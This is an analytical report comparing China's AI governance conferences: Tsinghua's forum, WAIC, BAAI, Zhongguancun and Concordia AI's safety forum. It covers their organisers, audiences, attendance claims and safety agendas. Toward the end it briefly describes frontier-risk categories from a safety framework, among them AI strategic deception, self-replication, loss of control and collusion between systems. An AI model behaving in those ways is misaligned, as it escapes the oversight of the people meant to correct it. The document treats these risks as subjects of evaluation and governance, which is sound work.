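# Tsinghua's International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum and China's other AI policy conferences

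## The five events and who runs them

The International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum ("the Tsinghua forum" for short) is a yearly academic conference about how governments, companies and international bodies should manage artificial intelligence. Tsinghua University in Beijing started it in December 2020 and now organises it with universities outside mainland China. The latest edition opened on 2 December 2026 at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST).

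China has other regular conferences where people debate AI policy, and four are useful to compare with Tsinghua's forum. The World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai is a state-backed trade fair, conference and diplomatic meeting, held each July in recent years. The Zhongguancun Forum is Beijing's annual state-backed science and technology forum, with one day on AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, holds a research conference each June. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation working on AI safety and governance, hosts a safety forum each summer.

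The five events amount to four separate gatherings, because Concordia AI holds its forum inside WAIC. The Tsinghua institute that runs the Tsinghua forum in December also runs a one-day session at WAIC in Shanghai in July. The two are easy to confuse because they have similar names and subjects, but they are separate events.

### The Tsinghua forum

The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), a research institute that Tsinghua set up in 2020, organises the forum for the university. Its dean is Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy. A vice-chair of Tsinghua's University Council, one of the university's senior leaders, heads the institute's management committee, according to *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (Xie, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The same vice-chair spoke for Tsinghua at the openings in Melbourne in 2025 and Hong Kong in 2026.

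There have been seven editions so far.

| Year | Dates | Organisers and place | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18–19 December | Tsinghua (I-AIIG) | International AI Cooperation and Governance in the Post-COVID World |
| 2021 | 4–5 December | Tsinghua | To Build a Balanced and Inclusive AI Governance System |
| 2022 | 9–10 December | Tsinghua | AI Governance and International Cooperation for a Resilient Future |
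| 2023 | 8–9 December | Tsinghua and HKUST, in Hong Kong | None listed |
| 2024 | 2–3 December | Tsinghua, the National University of Singapore (NUS) and HKUST, in Singapore | International Cooperation on AI Governance |
| 2025 | 26–28 November | Tsinghua, the University of Melbourne, NUS and HKUST, in Melbourne | Inclusive AI: Who Builds, Who Benefits? |
| 2026 | Opened 2 December | Tsinghua, HKUST and NUS, in Hong Kong | Co-creating a Trustworthy, Safe and Inclusive AI Future: Global Cooperation and Governance in an Era of Human–Machine Symbiosis (translated) |

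Tsinghua hosted the first three forums alone, during the pandemic, with part of the audience online. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *About Previous Forums* (2024) lists the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) as "international supporting partner" in 2020 and 2021, and UN agencies for 2022. I-AIIG does not explain what a supporting partner does. It could mean providing money or speakers, or just giving permission to print a logo, so the phrase is weak evidence that the UN helped shape the programme.

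The forum first left mainland China in 2023, when it was held in Hong Kong, which is part of China but has its own legal system and government. The press release from HKUST (2023) describes the event as jointly run by the two universities. Their presidents co-chaired the organising committee, and the chairman of HKUST's council co-chaired the academic committee. UNDP and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, supported the forum, and I-AIIG also lists the Macau institute of the United Nations University as a supporter. The two-day programme included eight keynote speeches, a roundtable on global governance and a dialogue on AI ethics. At the forum, HKUST also signed a research and training agreement with Peng Cheng Laboratory, a large state laboratory in Shenzhen.

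NUS joined the following year and took its turn as host. *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2024*, the rapporteurs' summary by Koh, Norhashim and colleagues, records four keynote speakers, nine panel sessions and 53 panellists in Singapore. Panels took up most of the programme, and there were half as many keynotes as in Hong Kong the year before.

The 2025 forum, in Melbourne, went further in the same direction. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Agenda of the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2026) gives the hourly schedule. The forum started with a public lecture and discussion on the evening of Wednesday 26 November. Thursday began with a half-hour opening ceremony and a one-hour plenary, which Xue moderated, followed by four one-hour panels, a public talk and a seminar. I-AIIG also had a slot that afternoon to release its own report. Friday had three more panels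 and ended with a lunch and roundtable. The forum used a single venue on the Melbourne campus and had no exhibition or parallel tracks, so one person could have attended every session.

The agenda is good evidence of what the organisers planned but weaker evidence of what happened. I-AIIG posted it in January 2026, about six weeks after the event, but the panel descriptions are still in the future tense. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025) also covers the opening and the plenary, with the same speakers and quotes from most of them. The agenda is the safer source for dates, because the second account is dated 10 November, more than two weeks before the forum it describes in the past tense, and gives 27 November as a Wednesday when it was a Thursday.

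There is less evidence for Hong Kong in 2026, and it comes from the state press. Legal Daily's *“2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛”在香港举行* (2026), a reprint of a *People's Daily* story, lists two high-level dialogues and four thematic panels. If that count is complete, the number of panels fell from nine in Singapore to seven in Melbourne and four in Hong Kong. Xie also mentions the first "Hong Kong Rule of Law and Global AI Governance Lecture", with Hong Kong's Secretary for Justice presiding.

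It is not clear how long the 2026 forum lasted. Every earlier edition ran for at least two days, but both reports give only 2 December. The forum may still have run longer, since reporters tend to go to the opening. *Experts advocate international AI cooperation, governance* (Song and Luan, 2021), a *China Daily* report on the 2021 forum, also gives a single date, 4 December, for an event that I-AIIG lists as running over two days.

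#### Moving among partner universities

From 2023 to 2025, the forum added partner universities without losing any. The newest partner provided the venue each year, which was HKUST in 2023, NUS in 2024 and Melbourne in 2025. By 2025 the forum had four co-hosts.

The 2026 edition broke the pattern in two ways. It returned to a university that had already hosted, and both press reports list only three organisers, leaving out Melbourne. Neither gives a reason. Melbourne may have joined for one year only, or it may have stayed involved in a lesser role that a short news item would omit. HKUST and NUS look like the standing partners, because each has co-hosted every year since joining, while Melbourne so far looks like a guest.

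The organisers have given only general reasons for moving the forum. In a 2023 HKUST release, a Tsinghua vice-president said the university wanted to use the forum for exchanges with partner universities. An NUS vice-provost made much the same point in Hong Kong in 2026, adding that close ties between universities help to build trust. Tsinghua co-organised all of the last four editions, but none took place on the Chinese mainland. Foreign academics and officials could therefore attend a Tsinghua event without going to Beijing, and a local university shared responsibility for the guest list.

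The host also shapes the programme. In Melbourne, all four speakers on one of the seven panels came from the University of Melbourne's computing school, and the programme included a public talk on AI and Indigenous languages. In Hong Kong in 2026, the local addition was the lecture on the rule of law. In their speeches, the Secretary for Justice and the chairman of HKUST's council both presented the city as the natural place for global talks on AI governance, citing its links to the mainland and the wider world. The chairman also cited its common-law system. A change in the forum's themes from one year to the next may therefore reflect the change of host more than a trend in Tsinghua's interests.

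#### Official backing

No Chinese ministry has been an organiser of any of the forum's seven editions. Tsinghua is a public university and hardly independent of the state, but the forum is formally a university event, and government officials take part as guests. Song and Luan reported that a vice-chairman of the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's top political advisory body, spoke in 2021. The officiating guests in Hong Kong in 2023 included the deputy heads of Beijing's two main offices in the city, the Liaison Office and the foreign ministry's commission, as well as Hong Kong's innovation secretary and a senior official from Malaysia's science ministry.

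The agenda for the Melbourne forum listed two UN figures and Tsinghua's vice-chair as opening speakers, but no Chinese government official. The presence of Chinese officials seems to depend on where the forum is held, and it is greatest in China.

### The two Beijing conferences

The Zhongguancun Forum is the oldest of the five. It began in 2007, eleven years before WAIC, and is named after the technology district in north-west Beijing where Tsinghua has its campus. Central government ministries and the national science academies organise it with Beijing's city government. President Xi Jinping addressed it by video in 2021, a sign of its rank.

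It now meets in spring and lasts several days, with dozens of parallel forums, an exhibition and events for trading technology. AI was a late addition to the programme, which also covers biotechnology, energy, space and other fields of Chinese science. A fair comparison with the Tsinghua forum would cover only the AI day.

The BAAI conference is narrower and younger. BAAI opened in November 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city of Beijing. Unlike I-AIIG, it trains and publishes AI models. It held its first conference in 2019 and its eighth in June 2026. The conference resembles a scientific meeting, with keynotes followed by parallel technical sessions, and has no diplomatic programme. The institute runs the event itself, and state support reaches the conference mainly through BAAI's own funding.

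### The World AI Conference and the forums inside it

WAIC is the largest of the five and has by far the most official backing. Shanghai's city government organises it with a group of central ministries and agencies, including the foreign ministry. Yang (2026), in *上海在書寫智能時代AI治理與發展新答卷*, dates the first one to 2018, making the 2026 edition the ninth. That edition's full title was the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, and it ran from 17 to 20 July, according to HKUST(GZ), HKUST's sister university in Guangzhou.

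The second half of that title dates from 2024 and refers to the diplomatic part, where governments send ministers. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, Premier Li Qiang spoke that year and China held a ministerial roundtable of more than 30 countries. In 2026 Xi gave the opening keynote. The day before, 29 countries had signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. The Tsinghua forum has never hosted diplomacy at this level.

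WAIC combines diplomacy with a very large trade fair. Yang reports more than 1,100 companies and 3,000 exhibits in 2026, in four halls at three sites across Shanghai. Those totals come from an opinion piece praising the city and are probably the organisers' own, but the event is clearly much larger than a two-day university forum. WAIC also added an academic conference in 2026, with 284 papers from nine countries.

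Much of WAIC's programme consists of forums that other organisations run. *“人工智能全球治理与可持续发展：挑战与应对”论坛举办* (Jiang, 2026) describes one on AI governance and sustainable development, held under the WAIC name at the Shanghai Expo Center on 17 July 2026. Fudan University and a governance centre that Fudan's president directs organised it, with Alibaba's cloud business as co-organiser. A Shanghai city official and a minister from Cameroon gave opening remarks, and the programme included keynotes and two roundtables. The centre also released a batch of its own reports and tools.

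Concordia AI works in the same way. It is a non-governmental organisation that does research and advisory work on AI safety, and it publishes *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter that recorded the 2024 roundtable. Its main public event, held within WAIC in 2024, 2025 and 2026, is a forum on the safety and governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The forum has no ministry of its own behind it, but WAIC gives it a place on the programme of a state-backed conference when foreign officials and scientists are already in Shanghai.

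This makes the events harder to compare. If Concordia AI's sessions count towards WAIC, then WAIC looks more concerned with safety than its state organisers may be, and the two events will seem to share speakers only because one contains the other. Tsinghua's WAIC session creates a similar problem, since it would make WAIC and the Tsinghua forum look closer than they are. The sensible rule is to credit each forum to the organisation that chose its speakers, and to treat the part of WAIC that the state organisers run themselves, especially the opening and the High-Level Meeting, as a separate item.

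## Who each event is for

An outsider can judge whom an event is for by checking who is invited to speak, who attends or watches, and how senior the officials are. The organisers choose the speakers, so the speaker list shows whom they want heard. Governments decide whom to send, so an official's rank is a rough sign of how much the event matters to that government. Turnout is the hardest of the three to use, because organisers do their own counting and don't all count the same thing.

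### The attendance figures

BAAI's conference has the largest attendance figures. The institute's press release on the June 2026 event, carried by Barchart (2026), reports more than 10,000 participants on site and more than 5 million online viewers. The main figure for WAIC the following month is a forecast of more than 1,400 international guests, from the Shanghai Municipal Government's 24 June visitor guide, *WAIC 2026* (2026).

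Nearly 100 experts from six countries attended the Tsinghua forum in Melbourne in 2025, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG. Neither Legal Daily nor Xie gives a headcount for the 2026 forum in Hong Kong. The institute's one-day session at WAIC in July 2026 drew more than 300 people and 150,000 online views, according to its *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026).

| Event | Figure | What it counts |
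|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua forum, Melbourne 2025 | Nearly 100 | Experts taking part |
| Tsinghua forum, Hong Kong 2026 | None in the two press reports | – |
| Tsinghua's WAIC session, 2026 | Over 300 | People attending in person |
| | Over 150,000 | Online views |
| WAIC 2026 | Over 1,400 | International guests expected |
| BAAI conference, 2026 | Over 10,000 | Participants on site |
| | Over 5 million | Online viewers |

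The figures in the middle column count different things, so they are a poor guide to the events' relative sizes. BAAI's conference is almost certainly not seven times the size of WAIC, because the 1,400 leaves out WAIC's Chinese guests and everybody who bought a ticket to see the robots. The Melbourne figure covers experts, so it probably leaves out the local people who came to the public lecture. An online view may last an hour or a few seconds, and one person can account for several.

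The individual attendance figures are also less reliable than they look. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a Chinese briefing of 7 July that promised "more than 1,400 guests", without the word "international". If that wording is right, fewer foreigners came than the Shanghai guide suggests. BAAI's release describes little beyond the opening ceremony, so its 10,000 may be registrations. I-AIIG's account of Melbourne is dated before the forum opened, so its "nearly 100" could be the guest list rather than a count of attendees.

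The most useful attendance figure for the Zhongguancun Forum is the one for its AI day alone. For Concordia AI's forum, it is the number of people in its own room, which nobody can work out from WAIC's total.

### Tsinghua in Melbourne, Hong Kong and Shanghai

The experts in Melbourne came from China, Australia, Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. All but China are rich countries, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, although the forum's theme was who builds AI and who benefits from it. Two UN figures at the opening partly made up for this: Tshilidzi Marwala, who heads the United Nations University and ranks as an under-secretary-general, and Jean Todt, the UN's special envoy for road safety. Tsinghua I-AIIG also mentions representatives of Microsoft, Google and China Telecom, but not how senior they were.

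In Hong Kong a year later, the organisers invited specialists in law, public policy and education as well as AI, and the topics included children's wellbeing. Legal Daily says the speakers in the high-level dialogues came from mainland China, Singapore, Britain and international organisations. It doesn't mention the United States or Australia, but the report is short and may have omitted some speakers. The most senior official in either press report is Hong Kong's Secretary for Justice, who is part of the city's government, not the central government. The audience seems to be academics and policy specialists, with officials there to open the proceedings.

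Tsinghua hosted both the WAIC session in Shanghai and the Melbourne forum, so comparing them is a good way to see how much the setting matters. Tsinghua I-AIIG names 24 people who spoke, chaired a discussion or launched something in Shanghai, for an audience of more than 300. Melbourne seems to have had more speakers and a smaller audience. One of its seven panels had four speakers. If the others were about that size, some 40 people appeared on stage over the two days, which would be a large share of the "nearly 100 experts". The Melbourne forum was closer to a working meeting, in which many of the guests also presented.

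The guests were different too. Six of the 24 in Shanghai worked for UN bodies, including Alexander De Croo, the head of the UN Development Programme, who gave the keynote. A former president of Mongolia joined the high-level dialogue. Apart from one American advisory firm, the companies on the programme were Chinese, among them Huawei and the vehicle-testing arm of China Merchants, a state-owned group. No American technology company was listed, whereas Microsoft and Google had both sent people to Melbourne.

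The two settings therefore seem to offer Tsinghua different advantages. In Shanghai, it can draw on WAIC's audience. Senior UN people have other reasons to be in the city that week, and a report launched there reaches far more people. I-AIIG calls the 2026 session its largest in four years at WAIC. Tsinghua's own forum runs for two days instead of one and includes Western academics and at least some American companies. These are only two events, held eight months apart, and the Melbourne account gives no online figure to compare with the 150,000 views.

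### Researchers and officials in Beijing

BAAI's conference is for people who build AI. According to its release, participants included more than 200 leading scholars, more than 40 chief executives, founders and chief scientists of AI companies, and more than 30 scientists under the age of 30. The release also mentions "thousands of prominent researchers", which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 200 unless "prominent" is used loosely. The keynote speakers were Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of modern cryptography, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). Both have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. According to Barchart, 14 Turing Award winners have spoken at the conference over its eight editions.

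The release names no government officials, Chinese or foreign. Some may have been in the audience, but BAAI evidently didn't think they would help promote the event. The release also names no one from an American AI company in 2026, although it mentions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a keynote at an earlier edition. Foreign participation at BAAI seems to depend on scientific reputation, and the most obviously underrepresented groups are diplomats, lawyers and campaigners.

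Central ministries help run the Zhongguancun Forum, and officials are part of its intended audience. Its exhibition and technology-trading events also attract companies looking for buyers. It is unclear how many of these people attend the AI day. Xi's 2021 video address is not evidence of who does, because he was speaking to a forum on science in general.

### Whom WAIC serves

WAIC has several audiences, which hardly meet. The public can buy tickets through an app, watch an obstacle race for robot dogs and follow "city walk" routes to AI displays in Shanghai's shopping centres. For business visitors, the Shanghai Municipal Government announced 172 delegations of buyers and events for investors and start-ups. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of short commentaries on WAIC 2026, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes a packed, sweltering exhibition hall. The leaders gave their speeches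 in a separate building across the street.

Concordia AI's forum is for a much smaller group within this crowd. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes safety discussions at WAIC that brought together state laboratories, university institutes, standards bodies and leading model developers. These are the natural audience for a forum on frontier AI. But the same collection reports that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, so a developer's attendance is weak evidence of interest in safety. The heads of government at WAIC's opening should not count towards Concordia AI's audience.

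#### The guests at the top

WAIC drew much higher-ranking guests in 2026. Xi's keynote was his first in-person speech at the conference, where Premier Li Qiang had represented the leadership for the previous two years. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) lists the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and UN secretary-general António Guterres. KrASIA's *Xi dabbles in “AI diplomacy” at Shanghai forum with Thai, Cambodian PMs* (2026), a reprinted Nikkei Asia report, adds the secretary-general of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states.

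A government that sends a high-ranking representative to Shanghai values being there, but its reasons may have little to do with the conference. Thailand and Cambodia, for example, had fought on their border late the year before, and Chinese state media presented Beijing's meetings with their prime ministers as part of its efforts to settle the dispute.

The Chair's Statement also says that participants came from "more than 100 countries and international organizations". This total combines countries and organisations, and covers business leaders and scholars as well as officials, so it is not a count of government delegations.

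#### American absences

Neither the Chair's Statement nor the Nikkei report lists an American official, an American AI company or any Western head of government among those present. Both mention only the most important guests, so American officials or companies may have attended without being listed. American specialists did attend, including Sacks and Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group. Triolo toured the exhibition and spoke on a panel.

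According to Tanner and colleagues, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta joined the leaders of the G7 (a group of rich democracies) for a working lunch in France that June. A White House adviser spoke at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. Tanner and colleagues mention no American official or company in their entry on WAIC. Any American presence in Shanghai was probably too junior to be worth reporting, though this is only an inference from the lack of any mention.

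#### An open meeting or a diplomatic platform?

The organisers present WAIC as a meeting for the whole world, with some evidence. The UN secretary-general attended, and the UN's technology envoy summed up a roundtable at Fudan University's session, where Asian and African partners compared their needs. One strand of the 2026 programme aimed to strengthen links between the Asia-Pacific and Europe. Foreign critics of Chinese policy could attend and publish what they thought.

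Several outside analysts think WAIC has the narrower purpose of winning over developing countries. George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group told Nikkei that Beijing now uses the conference to deliver its main messages on AI cooperation and safety. He also thinks China sees a chance to look like the steadier partner for emerging economies, which American export controls leave unsure of access to American models. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, says Beijing is openly recruiting friends "not from the west, but from the far larger rest", and that policymakers in Washington "are not the target audience".

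The 29 countries that signed the WAICO agreement fit the same pattern. Graylin and colleagues found no major Western democracy among them. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noticed few African countries, which is awkward for a body meant to serve the developing world. But Africa's small share of the signatures doesn't mean that Africans stayed away from WAIC. Signing a treaty is a much bigger step than attending a conference, and Cameroon's telecommunications minister spoke at Fudan's session there.

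Governments can also attend without taking China's side, and can join both Chinese and American-led groups. Kazakhstan's president came to Shanghai, and his country was reportedly a founding member of WAICO. A few weeks earlier, Kazakhstan had also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI.

Costigan's account may also leave out part of the intended audience. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the same DigiChina collection that Chinese leaders now have more reason to show that they share foreign concerns about AI safety. As an example, Lu cites a call for international "red lines" on AI signed by more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state. Chinese companies also follow official speeches for hints about future policy.

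On balance, the diplomatic reading fits the top of the programme better. Anyone could buy a ticket, but the foreign leaders on the published guest lists all came from Asian countries outside the rich Western alliances. The diplomatic reading fits the exhibition much less well, because most of the activity there is Chinese companies selling to Chinese customers. A full list of the government delegations, with the rank of each delegation's leader, would be a fairer test than the total of 100. The organisers' description would be much easier to accept if more than a few European or Japanese ministers came.

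## What each event means by governance and safety

People at these events use "AI safety" to mean at least three different things. Some mean severe risks from frontier AI, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, or a loss of control, where an AI system acts in ways its developers and users can no longer correct or stop. Others mean security, which covers cyberattacks, data leaks and the state's control over technology. The phrase can also mean social harms, such as job loss, harm to children, or the exclusion of poor countries and minority languages.

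Governance is a broader term than safety and covers the laws, standards, treaties and company rules that people use to manage AI. A governance session may have little to do with safety of any kind, for example if it's about which countries get computing power.

Translation adds to the confusion. Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) discusses *anquan*, a Chinese word that means both safety and security. An official who promises *anquan* may mean protection against rogue AI, hackers or both. The Communist Party's most important meeting of 2024 made overseeing AI *anquan* a national priority, and Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* notes that the Party grouped it with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters.

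"Controllable" is equally ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina that control in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi used a more specific term at WAIC 2026, when he called for better measures against "loss of control" (*shikong*). Arcesati knows of no earlier case where he applied it specifically to AI, but she doubts that the term makes clear what he is worried about. It isn't clear that China's leaders share foreign safety researchers' concern about alignment, or whether an AI system's goals match what people intended.

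The three meanings also overlap. If a frontier model helped criminals shut down a power grid, that would be both a severe risk and a security failure. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, told a closed-door meeting at WAIC 2026 that frontier AI has three main risks: misuse, long-horizon loss of control and "cognitive erosion". If cognitive erosion means people lose the habit of thinking for themselves, Yao's list includes a social harm.

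### Counting the sessions

The simplest way to measure an event's emphasis on safety is to count the sessions with "safety" in the title. The 2025 forum in Melbourne is well suited to this because Tsinghua I-AIIG published a description of every panel.

| Panel in Melbourne | Main subject | Closest meaning of safety |
|---|---|---|
| The University Disrupted | What universities are for if machines do knowledge work | Social harms |
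| AI Literacy for Whom and for What? | Who learns to use AI, and who benefits | Social harms |
| From Risks to Responses: Collective Action for AI Safety | "Real-world" risks and how to reduce them | Unclear |
| AI for Industry, AI for Society | Industrial growth that also benefits society | Mostly none |
| People, Economy, Governance and Human Development | Inequality within and between countries | Social harms |
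| Cultural Alignment & Low-Resource Languages | Cultural bias in language models | Social harms |
| Technical Approaches for Responsible AI | Explaining and checking what AI systems produce | None exactly |

One of the seven panels had AI safety in its title, and even that one is hard to classify, because the organisers promised a shared map of the most important risks but didn't name any. The speakers included a manager of learning technology at an Australian university and a Microsoft director of legal affairs, so weapons and loss of control were probably not the main subjects. Four of the seven panels were mainly about social harms, which suits the year's theme of inclusive AI.

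Safety's share of the programme depends heavily on what is counted. The panels, lecture, plenary, public talk and seminar total about 12 hours, and the one-hour safety panel was about 8% of that. But counting only panels leaves out the plenary's opening address by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist best known in this field for work on keeping AI under human control. *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum*, from the University of Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics (CAIDE), advertised the whole event as three days on "the importance of ensuring AI safety", a description that would make the share 100%.

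In Hong Kong a year later, the four thematic panels covered growth, law and standards, AI literacy, and children's well-being. None was obviously about severe risks, although the forum's theme included the word "safe". Children's well-being is a safety subject if social harms count, and the panel on standards may have discussed safety testing. Reclassifying one panel would change the safety share by 25 percentage points, so the drop from one panel in seven to none in four is no evidence that Tsinghua has lost interest in safety.

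Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) has the best count for WAIC, with 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025. WAIC had more than 100 smaller forums in 2025, so the share was less than 16%, which looks close to Melbourne's 14%.

The resemblance is a coincidence. Concordia AI counted governance as well as safety, so nearly the whole Tsinghua forum would qualify under its rule. The counts also use different units. A Melbourne panel lasted an hour, while a WAIC forum can last half a day or more and contain several panels. Tsinghua's own WAIC session in 2026, on "possible pathways for global AI governance", would count toward Concordia AI's total but not toward a count of titles with "safety" in them.

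A forum can also cover safety without mentioning it in its title. At WAIC 2026, Fudan University held a forum on governance and sustainable development, and the organisers released a report there on the risks of artificial superintelligence, according to CGAIG's *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026), an announcement by the university's governance centre.

Finally, counting forums gives a side event the same weight as a plenary. The count rose only from 15 to 16, but 2025 was the first year in which WAIC devoted one of its plenaries to AI safety, which was probably a bigger change than several extra side events would have been.

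### WAIC's plans, pledges and statements

WAIC is the only one of the five events that regularly produces diplomatic documents. These documents are better evidence of official priorities than session titles are, because officials have to agree on the wording, but they are less useful for predicting what anyone will do.

#### The 2025 action plan

The text is available as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), and it has 13 points. Most are about development, including innovation, industry, computing infrastructure, data and energy. Point 10 is the one on safety. It covers:

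- risk assessment, with stricter management for riskier kinds of AI
- a system for testing and evaluating AI
- sharing information about threats, and emergency response
- data security and the protection of personal information
- research to make AI more transparent and easier to interpret
- ways of tracing AI services, to prevent misuse.

Other points contain smaller safety provisions. Point 5 includes technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, point 9 includes regular safety checks on AI in public services, and point 12 includes platforms for countries to recognise each other's safety assessments. The plan mentions neither weapons nor loss of control. Many of its measures would help against severe risks, but a government could carry out most of point 10 while thinking only about data leaks and fraud.

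Concordia AI read the plan as a sign of strong support for international safety measures, but doubted it would have much effect, because China had published it under WAIC's name rather than directly as a central government policy and the plan didn't identify a body to carry it out. The ministerial meeting at the same conference gives some support to those doubts. Risk prevention was on the agenda, but the official summary put more emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries.

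#### The safety plenary and the company pledges

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) organised the three-hour 2025 plenary, "Development and Safety". CnAISDA, a coalition of Chinese institutions launched in Paris that February, presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. At the plenary, someone from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central economic planning agency, became the first official to confirm publicly that the founders had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government".

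Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAICT is a state-affiliated think tank that evaluates AI systems and helps write standards, so Yu has influence over how Chinese models are tested.

The most concrete result was an updated set of voluntary company commitments, first issued in December 2024. The first five, on safety teams, testing, data security, infrastructure security and model transparency, stayed the same. The sixth, on frontier safety research, expanded to include promises to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and do more to assess misuse in high-risk settings. A new seventh commitment covers taking part in international safety discussions. Five more companies signed, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo,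 bringing the total to 22.

This was a modest step. The revised sixth commitment no longer mentions robots or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and it doesn't define the frontier risks. CAICT also published 43 examples of how companies were keeping their commitments, but Concordia AI found them fairly generic, with little detail about any one company. An outsider would struggle to prove that a signatory had broken its commitments.

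#### The 2026 statement

Risk has a larger place in the Chair's Statement from WAIC 2026, which Jiemian published in full. Four of its 15 points are mainly about the dangers of AI, compared with one of 13 in the action plan:

- Point 7 is on security risks in general, and includes a promise that AI will always remain under human control.
- Point 8 is on frontier models and the threat they could pose to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It asks leading AI companies to develop their models with prudence and to build in guardrails.
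- Point 9 is on agents, which should have clear limits on what they may decide.
- Point 10 is on terrorists and organised criminals who use AI.

Point 6, on jobs and workers' rights, deals with a social harm. The first five points cover innovation, industry, open source, data and energy, so development still comes first. A chair's statement is the host's own summary and is not binding.

The increase in attention to risk looks real, but much of it concerns security. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, sees more discussion in China of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, particularly the risks to them from frontier models, according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news outlet. CnAISDA chose the same subject for the closed-door meeting where Yao spoke. More than 70 people attended, including science officials from foreign embassies, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue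 on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Security officials and safety researchers can both take the danger of an attack on a power grid seriously, whatever they think about superintelligence.

Ministries released further plans in Shanghai that week. CGAIG's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026), an article from a Chinese telecoms newspaper, describes an NDRC plan with eight initiatives, one of them on security governance. There was also an ethics plan, guided by the industry ministry. The NDRC plan partly answers Concordia AI's 2025 complaint because it carries the name of a central government body. But the main proposal in its security initiative, for open platforms to share best practices on AI safety, repeats the last sentence of point 10 in the action plan almost word for word, and was still only a proposal a year later.

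The closing speech by Shanghai's vice-mayor is one indication of how much governance and safety mattered to the hosts. It highlighted five trends, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). One was about secure, open and multilaterally governed systems, and another was a move from governance frameworks to action. The other three were technical breakthroughs, the use of AI in factories and daily life, and young talent.

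#### What WAICO is for

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at WAIC 2025 with three goals: cooperation on innovation, inclusive development and coordinated governance. Concordia AI thought the proposal had too little detail to judge. Months later, after Xi had promoted the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* still called the details "sparse".

The 2026 statement is clearer about WAICO's purpose, which is to narrow the AI gap between countries by helping developing ones build their skills and their ability to use and govern the technology. Diplomats call this capacity-building. The statement does not list preventing severe risks among WAICO's aims, although "governance" could include it.

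In Shanghai, Xi made similar offers to developing countries, including 5,000 places on AI training courses, regional cooperation centres and an early-warning system for disasters. Sacks and Triolo were sceptical about how much of this China would deliver. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina, says that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies haven't been very successful, though she finds this offer more attractive than most. For now, it makes more sense to judge WAICO as a development organisation than as a safety institute, starting with whether China provides the training places.

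### Severe risks at Concordia AI's forum

Concordia AI's forum has the narrowest subject of the five events. Concordia AI lists its four topics in 2024 as safety research, testing, guidance and international cooperation. By 2026 the organisers had renamed it the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum, and the main subjects in Concordia AI's summary are open weights, recursive self-improvement and global governance. Anybody can download and modify an open-weight model. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, possibly faster than people can check the results. The first two subjects are more specific than the 2024 topics and are closely tied to severe risks.

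The organisation's publications show what it means by safety much more clearly than forum titles can. In July 2025 it released a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed research institute, for companies that develop general-purpose models. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems, but not job loss or exclusion.

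The framework sets two kinds of threshold: a "yellow line", which is an early warning sign, and a "red line", which is a level of danger that nobody should accept. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where its developer can release it with routine precautions. In the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger safeguards and a more limited release. In the red zone, development or release should stop. In an accompanying technical report, all 18 leading models assessed against these thresholds fell in the green and yellow zones.

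The framework is much more specific than the company commitments that CnAISDA released the same week. To place a model in the yellow zone, a company has to choose a danger and a test, whereas under the commitments it can say it has assessed "frontier risks" without naming them. But the framework is voluntary, and its value depends on developers being willing to stop at a red line when a competitor might not.

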